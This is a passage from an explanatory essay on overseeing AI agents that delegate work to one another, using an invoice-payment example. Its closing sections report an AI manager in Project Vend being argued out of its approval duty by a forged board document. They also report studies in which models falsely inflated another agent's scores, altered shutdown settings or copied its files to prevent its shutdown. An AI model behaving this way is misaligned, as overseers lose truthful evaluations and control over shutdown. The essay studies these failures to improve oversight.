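The last step is indirect because the orchestrator has no contract with the scanning agent. The specialist may not want to reveal its supplier, because the supplier could then be hired directly, and the two links in the chain may use different monitoring methods. The orchestrator therefore has to rely on the specialist to assess how well the scanning agent reads handwriting, and has to judge the specialist's skill at that assessment separately from its skill at paying invoices. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could certify the specialist's monitoring process.

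A longer chain of attestations makes the orchestrator depend on more judgements it can't see. If each attestation is sound 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of four is entirely sound only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

### What a careless or false attestation does

Suppose the scanning agent misreads one delivery note in 100, or 20 of the 2,000. The specialist checks 50 notes at random and has about a 60% chance of finding no mistakes (0.99⁵⁰). If it finds none, it can truthfully sign a report that its check found no errors. The signature is valid, so the orchestrator accepts the report, and the company pays up to 20 suppliers the wrong amount.

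A more useful attestation would state how many notes the specialist checked, how it chose them and how many were wrong. A quality score alone, such as the 0.87 in Tomašev and colleagues' example, could come from a careful review of every note or from a guess.

The specialist also has a reason to judge the scanning agent's work generously. It answers to the company for that agent's mistakes, so reporting them could delay its own payment or lead to a claim against it. It might skip the check and sign anyway, or even invent a scanning agent, read the notes itself and charge for the work of both.

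The orchestrator can test for this by having someone reread a random sample. Suppose the specialist attests that at most one note in 200 is wrong, and a person rereads 100 of them. If the attestation is true, four or more mistakes would turn up only about 0.2% of the time, so finding that many is strong evidence that it is false. If the scanning agent actually misreads 5% of notes, rereading 100 would turn up four or more mistakes about three times in four. If it misreads 1%, that would happen only about 2% of the time. A small sample is therefore good at revealing an invented check, but it will usually miss an attestation that slightly understates the error rate.

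Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the specialist. With a zero-knowledge proof, the scanning agent could show that it ran an agreed computation correctly without revealing the data. However, Cai and colleagues note that such proofs still take a great deal of computation for large language models. Proving that the agreed model read the notes also wouldn't establish that it read them correctly.

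### Narrowing permissions at each hand-over

Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the damage even when an attestation is worthless. Under a rule Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation, an agent that delegates part of a task may pass on only the access that part requires, never its full set of permissions.

The orchestrator might have access to the whole ledger. The specialist would receive the 10,000 invoices, the matching bank details and authority to pay up to a limit. The scanning agent would receive read-only access to 2,000 scans, with no bank details or authority to pay. If someone hijacked the scanning agent, they could steal or misread delivery notes, but they couldn't take money from an account.

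Software can easily check that an agent grants only access it has, but deciding how much access the subtask requires is harder. A grant that included the bank details of 1,199 of the company's 1,200 suppliers would pass the first check because it is narrower than the original, even if the subtask required far fewer. The framework therefore adds rules about which permissions an agent may grant at all, alongside the external verifier's check. If a sudden fall in reputation cancelled an agent's permissions, the cancellation would extend along the whole chain.

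These limits work only if the company's own systems enforce them. Even then, they restrict only what the scanning agent can fetch from the ledger, so the specialist could still paste bank details into a message to it. The company can reduce this risk by giving the specialist less data. For example, the specialist could order a payment to "supplier 417" while the bank details stay in the payment system.

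### Liability firebreaks

In the DeepMind framework, a party that is harmed claims compensation from the party it contracted with. If the scanning agent's mistake costs the company money, the company claims from the specialist. The specialist can't avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor, but it can try to recover the money from the scanning agent. In practice these claims would fall on the firms behind the agents, since the agents have no money of their own unless an operator has put down a deposit.

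Tomašev and colleagues fear that a long chain of delegation will create an "accountability vacuum", because the user who wanted the job done is too far from whoever did it. They propose liability firebreaks, points fixed in the contract where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for fresh authority. An agent that accepts responsibility in effect insures the user against its subcontractors.

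Suppose there is a firebreak at the point where the specialist wants to hire the scanning agent. The specialist expects about 20 misread notes, and each wrong payment costs $398 on average, so accepting responsibility would cost it about $7,960. If its fee for the job is $1,000, it should refuse. The finance director would then learn, before any payment goes out, that the specialist considers the handwritten notes too risky to guarantee. The director could pay for a fuller check or have staff read the notes.

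This works only if the agent estimates the risk well and its operator can pay. An operator with no assets loses nothing by accepting unlimited responsibility, so the company would need a deposit or insurance to back the promise. Compensation can't make leaked bank details private again. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, but they haven't tested the idea, and they don't say how many firebreaks a chain should have or who decides where they go.

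### Finding the cause after a failure

The company has to know which agent caused a failure before it can claim compensation or avoid the same failure next time. A person could read the logs, but a job with several agents may produce thousands of entries.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models could identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. They collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, with labels for the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best of three methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 weren't accurate enough for practical use either.

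Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better. At the 2025 accuracy, a company that banned whichever agent the method identified as responsible would ban the wrong one almost half the time. The method could still help decide which logs a person should read first.

Deng and colleagues take a narrower approach, comparing four records instead of asking a model for its opinion: the decision, the actions the model requested, the actions the harness ran and the resulting changes in the business data. The earliest mismatch shows where to look. If a payment was approved but the model never requested it, the model probably lost track of it. The harness is at fault if it never ran a payment the model requested. Fixed rules correctly classified all 120 artificial faults and 20 clean cases, but the researchers had designed the faults to fit the categories, so real failures will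 be messier. An auditor can use the method only if the system kept all four records.

Neither approach directly tests whether the orchestrator should have chosen that agent. In principle, a method that identifies the agent and step responsible for a failure could point to the orchestrator's assignment. But the overall accuracy figures don't show how often it would, and a bad assignment is easy to miss in a log because the choice looks routine and the visible mistake comes 5,000 invoices later, from the chosen agent. The four-record comparison only checks whether the system followed an approved decision, so a terrible assignment would pass if everyone carried it out faithfully.

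An auditor could test whether the choice of agent mattered by rerunning the job. Suppose the outside agent paid a batch of duplicate bills. The auditor gives that batch to the outside agent and to the specialist 20 times each, in a copy of the system where no money moves. If the outside agent pays the duplicates in 18 runs and the specialist in one, the choice of agent made a large difference. If both pay them in 18 runs, the fault probably lies in the instructions or the data, and replacing the agent would help little.

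Even when the difference is large, whether the orchestrator chose badly depends on the evidence in the decision record. If the record contains nothing about the outside agent except its card, the orchestrator chose badly. If the agent had passed a fair trial on duplicate bills the week before, the choice was reasonable, and the auditor should check whether the agent was still running the same model.

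## How much review is enough, and how review can hide a weak agent

Rerunning a batch of invoices 40 times may be worthwhile after a serious failure, but it would make no sense to rerun every task that many times. For a small task, the time and computation that review takes can outweigh the harm from the mistake it prevents.

Suppose again that an orchestrator makes a bad assignment 5% of the time, and that an approver catches 80% of those. If a bad assignment costs $20, like the badly translated letter, each review saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $20, or $0.80, on average. A review that costs $1 in computing and delay therefore loses money. In the invoice job, choosing the outside agent over the specialist would mean wrongly paying about 42 more invoices at $398 each, or about $16,700 in total. The same review would save about $670 on average. False alarms, which are common when an overseer screens agent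 cards, would make review less worthwhile in both cases.

Tomašev and colleagues apply similar reasoning to delegation as a whole. Negotiating terms, drawing up a contract, verifying the result and the orchestrator's own reasoning all add overhead. They therefore propose a "complexity floor", below which an orchestrator may skip these procedures and carry out the task directly. It would cover tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant. They also note that a critical task may need so much monitoring that hiring a person becomes cheaper than using an AI agent.

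### Which tasks need more review

Four of the task characteristics in the DeepMind framework matter most for deciding how closely to review an assignment.

| Characteristic | Little or no review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality (how much a failure costs) | Drafting a payment reminder | Paying 9,400 invoices |
| Reversibility (whether anyone can undo the effects) | Sorting invoices into folders | Sending bank details to another firm |
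| Uncertainty (how predictable the result is) | A routine job for an agent with 40,000 past payments | A new kind of job for an agent known only from its card |
| Verifiability (how easily someone can check the result) | Adding up a column of figures | Judging whether a supplier's complaint is fair |

Reversibility helps little when errors are hard to detect. The company can correct a wrong budget category at any time, but only if someone notices it. If errors are easy to detect and undo, the company can leave the choice of agent to the orchestrator and check the finished work. Reviewing the choice in advance is most valuable when the effects are permanent and the result is hard to check, as with the suppliers' bank details.

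An orchestrator can also make a task easier to verify by dividing it differently. Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which an orchestrator keeps splitting a task until someone can check the result of every part. This is another reason to separate matching from paying in the invoice job. But each part needs its own assignment decision, so every split adds to the choices that need review.

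The company should set the level of review with fixed rules, as it should for consulting an advisor, because an orchestrator that rates its own risks could avoid review by underestimating them.

### When switching agents costs too much

Close monitoring can cause trouble if the orchestrator reassigns a task after every doubtful result. Tomašev and colleagues warn that switching agents partway through wastes resources, and that an orchestrator has to take this waste into account before it switches.

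In a hypothetical case, the specialist handles the 10,000 invoices in 20 batches, each taking 10 minutes, and the orchestrator estimates that another agent would need eight minutes per batch. The handover would take 15 minutes because the replacement has to load the record of which invoices are already paid. Switching would therefore save time overall with 15 batches left, when it would cut 30 minutes of work, but not with five left, when it would cut only 10.

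If the estimate was wrong, the specialist may soon look faster again, and the orchestrator may hand the work back. Ten needless switches would add 150 minutes to a job that should take 200, and each switch is another chance to lose track of a payment.

Frequent checks increase this risk. If each check wrongly faults a good agent 5% of the time, an agent checked after each of 20 batches has a 64% chance of being wrongly faulted at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Requiring two failed checks in a row would reduce this to under 5%, provided the checks err independently. The orchestrator could also switch agents only when the expected saving clearly exceeds the cost of switching, and ask a person to decide after two switches. These limits suit slow or mediocre work, but if an agent appears to be copying bank details, the company should cut off its access at once.

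### How correction hides a weak agent

Review can also distort the evidence an orchestrator uses to make its next assignment. For example, an agent might sort 1,000 invoices a day into budget categories and get 667 right. If a reviewer fixes 70% of the 333 mistakes, or about 233, the finance department receives about 900 correctly sorted invoices. Anyone who sees only the finished work would conclude that the agent is right 90% of the time.

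Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this effect masking: correcting an agent's output hides how often the agent itself is wrong. The raw success rate is the share of outputs that are right before anyone corrects them, and the corrected success rate is the share that are right afterwards. If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the corrected rate is the raw rate plus the errors that the reviewer fixes:

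corrected = raw + (1 − raw) × *c*

If the raw rate is 0.667 and *c* is 0.70, this gives 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70, or 0.90, which makes the agent look 35% better than it is.

The 35% partly reflects how Azevedo measures the raw rate. The agent in the paper's example is right 80% of the time, but the model's estimate drifts towards zero as old evidence expires, which lowers the raw rate to 0.667. If the company knew the true rate of 0.80, the corrected rate would be 0.94 and the agent would look only 17.5% better. A less pessimistic way of treating old evidence would therefore reduce the effect but not remove it.

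Masking also makes an agent's decline look smaller. If the agent's raw rate falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the corrected rate falls only from 0.94 to 0.88. A drop of 20 percentage points then looks like a drop of six, and with a reviewer that catches 95% of errors, it would look like a drop of one. The corrected rate therefore becomes less useful for judging the agent as the reviewer gets better.

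An orchestrator that reads only corrected rates will tend to give a weak agent more work. Suppose it sees the sorting agent's 90% and triples the workload to 3,000 invoices a day, while the reviewer can still check only 1,000. Those 1,000 contain about 100 mistakes after correction, but the other 2,000 contain about 667, so the overall success rate falls to about 74%. The orchestrator might also have passed over an unreviewed agent with a raw rate of 88%, which would have made 360 mistakes in the same 3,000 invoices.

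In Azevedo's simulations, basing an agent's authority on the corrected rate alone gave the agent 36% too much authority. This follows almost directly from the formula, because the simulator uses the same equations. Azevedo, an independent researcher and the preprint's only author, presents the experiments as internal checks of the model. They use synthetic data and one reconstructed software workflow with 2,400 items. The most heavily masked stage in that workflow had a raw rate of 62% and a corrected rate of 90%. The simulated reviewer always catches the same share of errors, and the agents never change their behaviour in response to review. These results don't show how common masking is in companies, but the effect requires only a reviewer that fixes mistakes and a record that leaves out the fixes.

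The same thing can happen to the orchestrator's own record. An approver that catches 80% of its bad assignments reduces the share of bad assignments among those that take effect from 5% to 1%, assuming the orchestrator replaces every refused assignment with a good one. A company that looked only at completed assignments might decide that the orchestrator no longer needs an approver, and removing the approver would return the share to 5%.

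Removing reviewers can do much more harm in a delegation chain. Imagine five agents in a row, each of which is right 80% of the time when its input is right and always wrong when it isn't. If a reviewer corrects 70% of the errors after every stage, about 92% of the final outputs are right. Without reviewers, only about 33% would be right (0.8⁵). A company that looks only at the 92% learns almost nothing about whether it can safely remove the reviewers.

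### Measuring the agent apart from its reviewer

Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction at every point where one agent hands work to another. This reveals the difference between the two rates. The reviewer's log of corrections isn't enough to find the raw rate, because it omits the mistakes the reviewer missed. For the sorting agent, the log would contain 233 corrections in 1,000 invoices, which would imply a raw rate of 76.7%, ten points too high.

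To correct this estimate, the company needs to know the reviewer's catch rate. It could secretly add 100 invoices with known mistakes and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 70, the 233 corrections imply about 333 mistakes in total (233/0.7) and a raw rate of 66.7%. The planted mistakes have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the company will overestimate both the catch rate and the agent's performance.

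A person could also carefully check a random sample of the agent's original outputs. The sample has to be random because reviewers often concentrate on difficult cases, which would make the agent look worse than it is. For low-stakes work, the company could instead leave a small share of outputs uncorrected and see how many cause problems later.

### How many outputs to review

The same formula gives the least review that will meet a quality target. If the reviewer checks a random share *s* of the outputs, it catches only *s* × *c* of the errors, so the corrected rate becomes raw + (1 − raw) × *c* × *s*. Setting this equal to the target and solving for *s* gives:

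*s* = (target − raw) / ((1 − raw) × *c*)

In Azevedo's example, the target is 0.80, the agent's raw rate is 0.55 and the reviewer catches 65% of errors. The company would have to review 0.25 / (0.45 × 0.65), or about 85%, of the agent's work to reach a fairly modest standard.

A better reviewer or a better agent would reduce this share.

| Raw rate | Share of errors caught | Share to review for a target of 0.80 |
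|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 85% |
| 0.55 | 0.85 | 65% |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 51% |

For 10,000 outputs, the agent with a raw rate of 0.70 needs about 3,400 fewer reviews than the one at 0.55. If each review costs $0.50, the company saves about $1,700, so it could pay the better agent up to about $0.17 more per output without losing money. An orchestrator that compares only the agents' prices would miss this saving.

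Some targets can't be met even if the reviewer checks every output. If the agent's raw rate is 0.55 and the reviewer's catch rate is 0.65, full review raises the rate to only 0.8425. Reaching 0.90 would require the company to review about 120% of the outputs. Azevedo concludes that the company shouldn't delegate the task in this case. The company needs a better agent, a better reviewer or a task split into easier parts.

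The formula assumes the reviewer never makes a correct output wrong. If the reviewer does this to 5% of the correct outputs it sees, the share of outputs that must be reviewed in the original example rises from 85% to 94%. The formula also assumes reviewers pick outputs at random, which is often wasteful. If simple checks can identify a difficult half of the outputs that contains 90% of the mistakes, reviewing only that half would bring the corrected rate to about 0.81, enough to meet the target.

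A share that is sufficient today may not stay sufficient, because agents and tasks change. Azevedo estimates how long a system can run before a person has to intervene by dividing its margin above the target by how fast its quality falls. The reconstructed software workflow could reach a success rate of about 0.86 against a target of 0.75, which leaves a margin of 0.064 after a deduction of 0.046 for the workflow's complexity. If quality falls by 0.012 per period, the margin lasts 5.3 periods. In simulations this formula overestimated the time by about 20%, so a company using it should check earlier than the estimate.

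### Should very reliable agents get less work?

Azevedo also derives a rule for how much of each kind of task to delegate. The rule gives an agent the most work on tasks where its raw success rate is 0.75, and much less on tasks where it is almost always right. This is strange, since an orchestrator would normally want to give an agent more of the work it does best.

The rule minimises the total of α² × *w* while requiring the delegated work to produce enough correct outputs. Here α is the amount delegated of one kind of task, and *w* is a weight equal to 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) for an agent with a raw success rate of *p* on that kind of task.

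An extra unit of work adds *p* correct outputs and 2α*w* to the cost. In the lowest-cost solution, the ratio of these amounts is the same for every kind of task, so α is proportional to *p*/*w*, or *p*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). Its square, *p*³(1 − *p*), is largest when *p* is 0.75, so α is too.

The peak depends on the weight. With no weight, α is proportional to *p*, so work rises steadily with the success rate. If the weight is instead the error rate, 1 − *p*, because each error takes effort to fix, α is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*) and rises much faster. The table compares the three rules, with work at a success rate of 0.75 set to 1.

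| Raw success rate | Azevedo's weight | No weight | Weighted by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.32 | 33 |

Azevedo's rule gives an agent about 2.5 times as large a share of the work it gets right half the time as of the work it gets right 99% of the time. The peak at 0.75 therefore comes from the choice of cost function rather than from the problem of dividing work.

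Azevedo's weight is the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about an unknown rate. The weight rises from 2 at a success rate of 0.50 to about 10 at 0.99, so the model treats near-perfect work as about five times as burdensome to oversee as work that succeeds half the time. Azevedo justifies giving a very reliable agent little work by noting that review of such work rarely finds errors. That is a good reason to review less of the work, but α measures how much work the agent gets, which Azevedo distinguishes from the amount of review.

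It is better to assign review according to the loss that one review is likely to prevent, (1 − *p*) × *c* × *L*, where *L* is the cost of a mistake. Suppose a reviewer catches 70% of errors in either kind of work. Checking a payment from an agent that is right 99.5% of the time prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.7 × $398, or $1.39. If a wrong budget category costs $2, checking the sorting agent's work prevents an average loss of 0.333 × 0.7 × $2, or $0.47. Reviewers should therefore check the payments first, even though the agent making them is far more reliable.

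### When a supervisor is worth paying for

An agent's ability is harder to see when a reviewer repairs its outputs, but a supervisor that only measures performance makes it clearer. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) uses an economic model to work out when such a supervisor is worth its cost.

In the model, a company can't see each agent's effort. It sees only a measure of the team's total output that includes random noise, and it bases part of every agent's pay on that measure. More noise makes this pay riskier, and the company has to compensate the agents for the risk, so it ties less of their pay to output and they make less effort. The company can use a mechanical monitor, which measures output with a fixed amount of noise, or pay a supervisor to reduce the noise. But the supervisor also cares about its own costs and needs an incentive to do the job well.

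For a team of fixed size, Ray finds that the supervisor is worth paying for at intermediate levels of noise. The table shows the company's profit in three cases, as a share of what it could make if it saw every agent's effort. Here *v* is the variance of the noise under the mechanical monitor. The price of output and the agents' cost and risk aversion are all 1, and the supervisor's cost parameter is 0.01 per agent.

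| Noise (*v*) | Mechanical monitor: 1/(1 + *v*) | Supervisor: (1 − 0.2√*v*)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 88% |
| 1 | 50% | 64% |
| 16 | 6% | 4% |

When there is little noise, the mechanical monitor is good enough. When there is a lot, the supervisor becomes too expensive to motivate.

If the company can also choose the size of its team, it should use fewer agents when there is more noise. Under some assumptions about how noise grows with the team, it needs to change nothing else, including the agents' incentives. The supervisor is then worth having only if it allows the company to run a larger team. Oddly, a stronger preference for safety, which Ray represents as greater risk aversion, leads to less monitoring, because a smaller team needs less of it.

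The model can't help a company decide which agents to monitor, because its main results assume all the agents are identical. It is also purely theoretical, and an agent built on a language model may not respond to rewards like the agents in the model. Its most useful lesson for the invoice company is to find out how well ordinary records already measure performance before paying for a supervisor. If the ledger reliably shows which payments were wrong, counting them may be enough.

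### The measured cost of one AI supervisor

*Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, measured the overhead and savings from using an AI supervisor. Its SupervisorAgent watches a team of agents as they work. It doesn't review how the orchestrator assigned the tasks, so the results are only indirect evidence about assignment review.

SupervisorAgent keeps its costs down by calling a language model only when a simple filter detects one of a few conditions. In the main test, these included an explicit error, five identical tool calls in a row, a result longer than 3,000 characters and a routine check every eight steps. The model could then approve the agent's behaviour, give the agent a hint, replace a result with a corrected or shortened version, or ask another agent to verify it.

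The main test added the supervisor to Smolagent, an existing agent system, and used GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.

| | Smolagent alone | With SupervisorAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.91% | 50.91% |
| Average tokens per question | 528,000 | 371,000 |
| Average time per question | 234 seconds | 321 seconds |

The supervisor reduced token use by about 30%, even after counting its own tokens, which made up about 15% of the new total. But each question took 37% longer. That tradeoff would suit a job that runs overnight, but not one where a customer is waiting for an answer.

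Most of the delay came from shortening long results. Without that function, the system took almost the same time as Smolagent alone, but the token saving fell to 16%. Without error correction, the system saved slightly more tokens than the full version, but accuracy fell to 47.88%. That drop is only about five questions, so it is weak evidence that the corrections helped.

Choosing a better system might have helped more than supervising this one. In the same comparison, a system called AWorld answered 60% of the questions, using about 128,000 tokens per question. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AWorld relies more on external tools, whose costs don't appear in the token count. Still, a company should compare agents before it pays to supervise a mediocre one.

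SupervisorAgent can also hide an agent's weaknesses. In one example, a search agent looking for a story about dogs on a company's website kept paging through the blog. The supervisor told it to use a search tool instead, and the system found the answer. Someone who saw only the final result would credit the search agent with a success that depended on the hint.

The number of interventions can reveal some of an agent's weaknesses that the final results hide. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* reports that less capable models triggered error correction much more often, frequently because of basic failures such as badly formatted tool calls. An orchestrator that recorded these corrections would have a rough sign of which agents needed the most help. It would still miss many subtle reasoning mistakes, because they often don't trigger the filter.

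## How AI reviewers fail: shared errors, favouritism, leniency and limited ability

An overseer that catches 80% of the bad assignments a company plants as a test may catch a much smaller share of those the company's orchestrator makes. It could approve the outside agent for the invoice job because of shared errors, favouritism, leniency or limited ability.

| Failure | What happens in the invoice job | How to recognise it |
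|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | The overseer finds the outside agent's card as convincing as the orchestrator did | It catches planted bad assignments but misses the orchestrator's own |
| Favouritism | The overseer rates the agent highly because both run on related models | Its rating changes when someone changes only the name of the agent's model |
| Leniency | The overseer notices that the agent has no payment record but approves it anyway | Its notes mention a serious problem that its verdict ignores |
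| Limited ability | The overseer doesn't see why one agent shouldn't both match and pay the invoices | It misses bad assignments from every source, and misses more as the jobs get harder |

Two of these failures can occur together, but distinguishing them matters because they need different remedies. A capable model might also deceive its reviewer deliberately, in which case error rates measured on honest mistakes would understate how often the reviewer errs.

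### Shared errors

Suppose an orchestrator chooses badly in 10% of cases, and a reviewer misses 20% of bad choices in general. If their errors are independent, 2% of all assignments are bad choices that the reviewer misses. If the reviewer instead misses 60% of the bad choices the orchestrator makes, the figure rises to 6%, although a test with planted bad choices might still show a catch rate of 80%.

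To find out which figure applies, the company could collect 100 of this orchestrator's past bad choices and count how many the reviewer catches. A sample of 100 is easily enough to distinguish a reviewer that misses 20% from one that misses 60%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

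This kind of agreement is a problem for an overseer that makes its own choice and compares it with the orchestrator's. Suppose the overseer is wrong half the time when the orchestrator is wrong. If they make the same wrong choice in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the overseer misses 30% of the orchestrator's mistakes. At 33%, it would miss about 17%, because two different wrong choices still show that the decision needs a closer look.

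More capable models tend to have more similar errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with an index that allows for chance agreement. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. A simple version of the index is:

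similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two models' results match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Unrelated models would score 0. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how likely each model was to give each answer.

One study divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind companies use as agents.

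### Does mixing model families help?

Buying the overseer and the orchestrator from different companies seems an obvious precaution. Kim and colleagues' regression gives a rough idea of how much this might help.

| Pair of models | How often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|
| 71-model dataset: different companies, average accuracy | 60% |
| 71-model dataset: same company, average accuracy | 62% |
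| 71-model dataset: different companies, both well above average (by one standard deviation) | 74% |
| 349-model dataset: different companies and architectures, average accuracy | 40% |
| 349-model dataset: same company and architecture, average accuracy | 54% |

In the 71-model dataset, which includes many proprietary models, using a different supplier made only two percentage points of difference. The benefit was larger in the other dataset, whose models are open, when the architecture also differed. But customers often can't find out a proprietary model's architecture. Models from different companies may also be more alike than they seem. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

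A stronger overseer can still be the better choice for a company, despite the 74%. Suppose that, on tasks the orchestrator gets wrong, a weaker overseer is also wrong 40% of the time and makes the same wrong choice as the orchestrator in 60% of those cases. A stronger one is wrong 25% of the time and makes the same wrong choice in 74% of those cases. The weaker overseer then misses 24% of the orchestrator's mistakes and the stronger one misses 18.5%, a smaller difference than their accuracy would suggest.

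Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 kinds of task. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. This is evidence about training rather than review, and they caution that all their results are correlations. All these models are also at least a year and a half old, and taking a multiple-choice exam is very different from choosing an agent.

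Kim and colleagues' experiment with job applicants is the closest either study comes to testing assignment. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 résumé-job pairs themselves. When one model's rating differed from the human rating, other models' ratings tended to differ in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65.

They then simulated up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 firms (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model picked at random from the set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% isn't all error. But many orchestrators could similarly reject the same good agent with an unusual description, and an overseer with similar preferences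 would miss the error.

The best remedy for shared errors is to give the overseer evidence that the orchestrator didn't use. Suppose the orchestrator assigns a task to an outside agent. An overseer that looks up the agent's past payments and finds none will object, even if it runs on the same model as the orchestrator. An overseer from a different company may well approve the assignment if it reads only the agent card.

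### Favouritism

A reviewer can appear to favour some models without preferring them. Suppose a strong model answers 80% of questions correctly and a weak one 60%. Both are right on 55% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on another 9%, so they agree on 64%.

If the strong and weak models each mark the other by comparing answers with their own, both score 64%, which is four points too high for the weak model and 16 points too low for the strong one. The scores are wrong because the marker accepts mistakes it shares and rejects correct answers it didn't reach itself.

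Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they graded models against another model's answers. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Some also greatly overrated models from their own company. In the invoice job, a general-purpose overseer that checks candidates against its own decisions could therefore rate a mediocre agent about as highly as the payments specialist.

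Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. The same models also answered a multiple-choice version of the questions, which gave the researchers an objective score.

One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

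The bias extended beyond models from the judge's own family. Across all the judges, the marks a model received rose with its similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained, and they were generally lower for the largest judges. Barring models from judging their own family would therefore remove only some of the bias.

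These experiments can't fully separate a preference for a familiar style from shared mistakes. But a company can at least test whether naming an agent's model affects the overseer's verdict, by having the overseer judge the same agent repeatedly with and without the name. If it approves the agent much more often with the name, hiding the name should help.

Hiding the agent's name won't help if the agent fails a trial on last year's invoices but the overseer approves it equally often with the name shown or hidden. The overseer may make the same mistakes as the agent or favour its writing style. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known correct answers. For agents, this means the overseer shouldn't produce the score when a ledger or a trial can supply it.

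### Leniency in Project Vend

Anthropic's Project Vend put one AI in charge of another in a tiny but real business. In the first phase, which Anthropic ran with Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius managed a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius set prices and kept the shelves stocked, but lost money.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash to put it under more pressure to perform. The CEO's job was to set business goals and approve strategies, according to The Decoder.

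The shop became profitable, but it isn't clear that the manager was the reason. Anthropic had also introduced newer models, better search and software for keeping track of customers. It kept changing the system throughout, so the phases can't be cleanly compared. *Project Vend*, MarketNews' summary of Anthropic's report, reports that procedures and price checks helped more than pressure from above.

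A test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went much worse. Within days, the journalists had talked Claudius into giving away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes", according to To Vima. They then staged a boardroom coup, using an official-looking document saying the board had suspended the manager's power to approve things and temporarily stopped for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to the manager, which discussed it with Claudius and gave in, so everything was free again.

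The manager made two mistakes that a reviewer approving task assignments could also make. It accepted a document about its own authority from the agent it was supposed to control, and it let itself be argued out of its main duty. The journalists were trying hard to break the system, as Anthropic wanted, so the test doesn't show how often a manager would give in to ordinary customers.

A fixed rule would have been harder for the agents to bypass. If the payment software blocks any sale below cost until a person approves it, the block applies whatever the two agents have persuaded each other to believe. A rule that no agent without a payment record may release money would work the same way.

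AI managers have since taken on larger jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs now runs businesses, including a café, in which a lead agent acts as chief executive over sub-agents that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

### Reviewers that protect other agents

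Reviewers may be more lenient when a bad mark would have serious consequences. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, tested whether models would protect another AI agent from being shut down. A supplement to a follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the six-scenario set-up in detail.

1. A fictional company asks the model to score 20 answers from another agent on mathematics, facts and science.
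2. The model's stored memory describes trust games it has played with this agent. The history is good, mixed or bad, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.
3. A policy document says that the company will shut down any agent whose average score is below 80%.
4. The agent's true score is below 80%, so an honest evaluation leads to its shutdown.

If the agent got 14 of the 20 answers right, the model could save it from shutdown by marking two wrong answers as correct. Nobody tells the model to protect the agent. In another scenario the model can edit the setting that controls the shutdown, and in two others it can copy the agent's files to a different server.

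All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, protected the other agent in some way, even when their history with it was bad. They did so more often when the history was good, and the highest rate in any case was 99%. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports that in a separate test by researchers in Stuttgart and Oxford, agents assigned to supervise another system tried to prevent its shutdown in 38.3% of cases.

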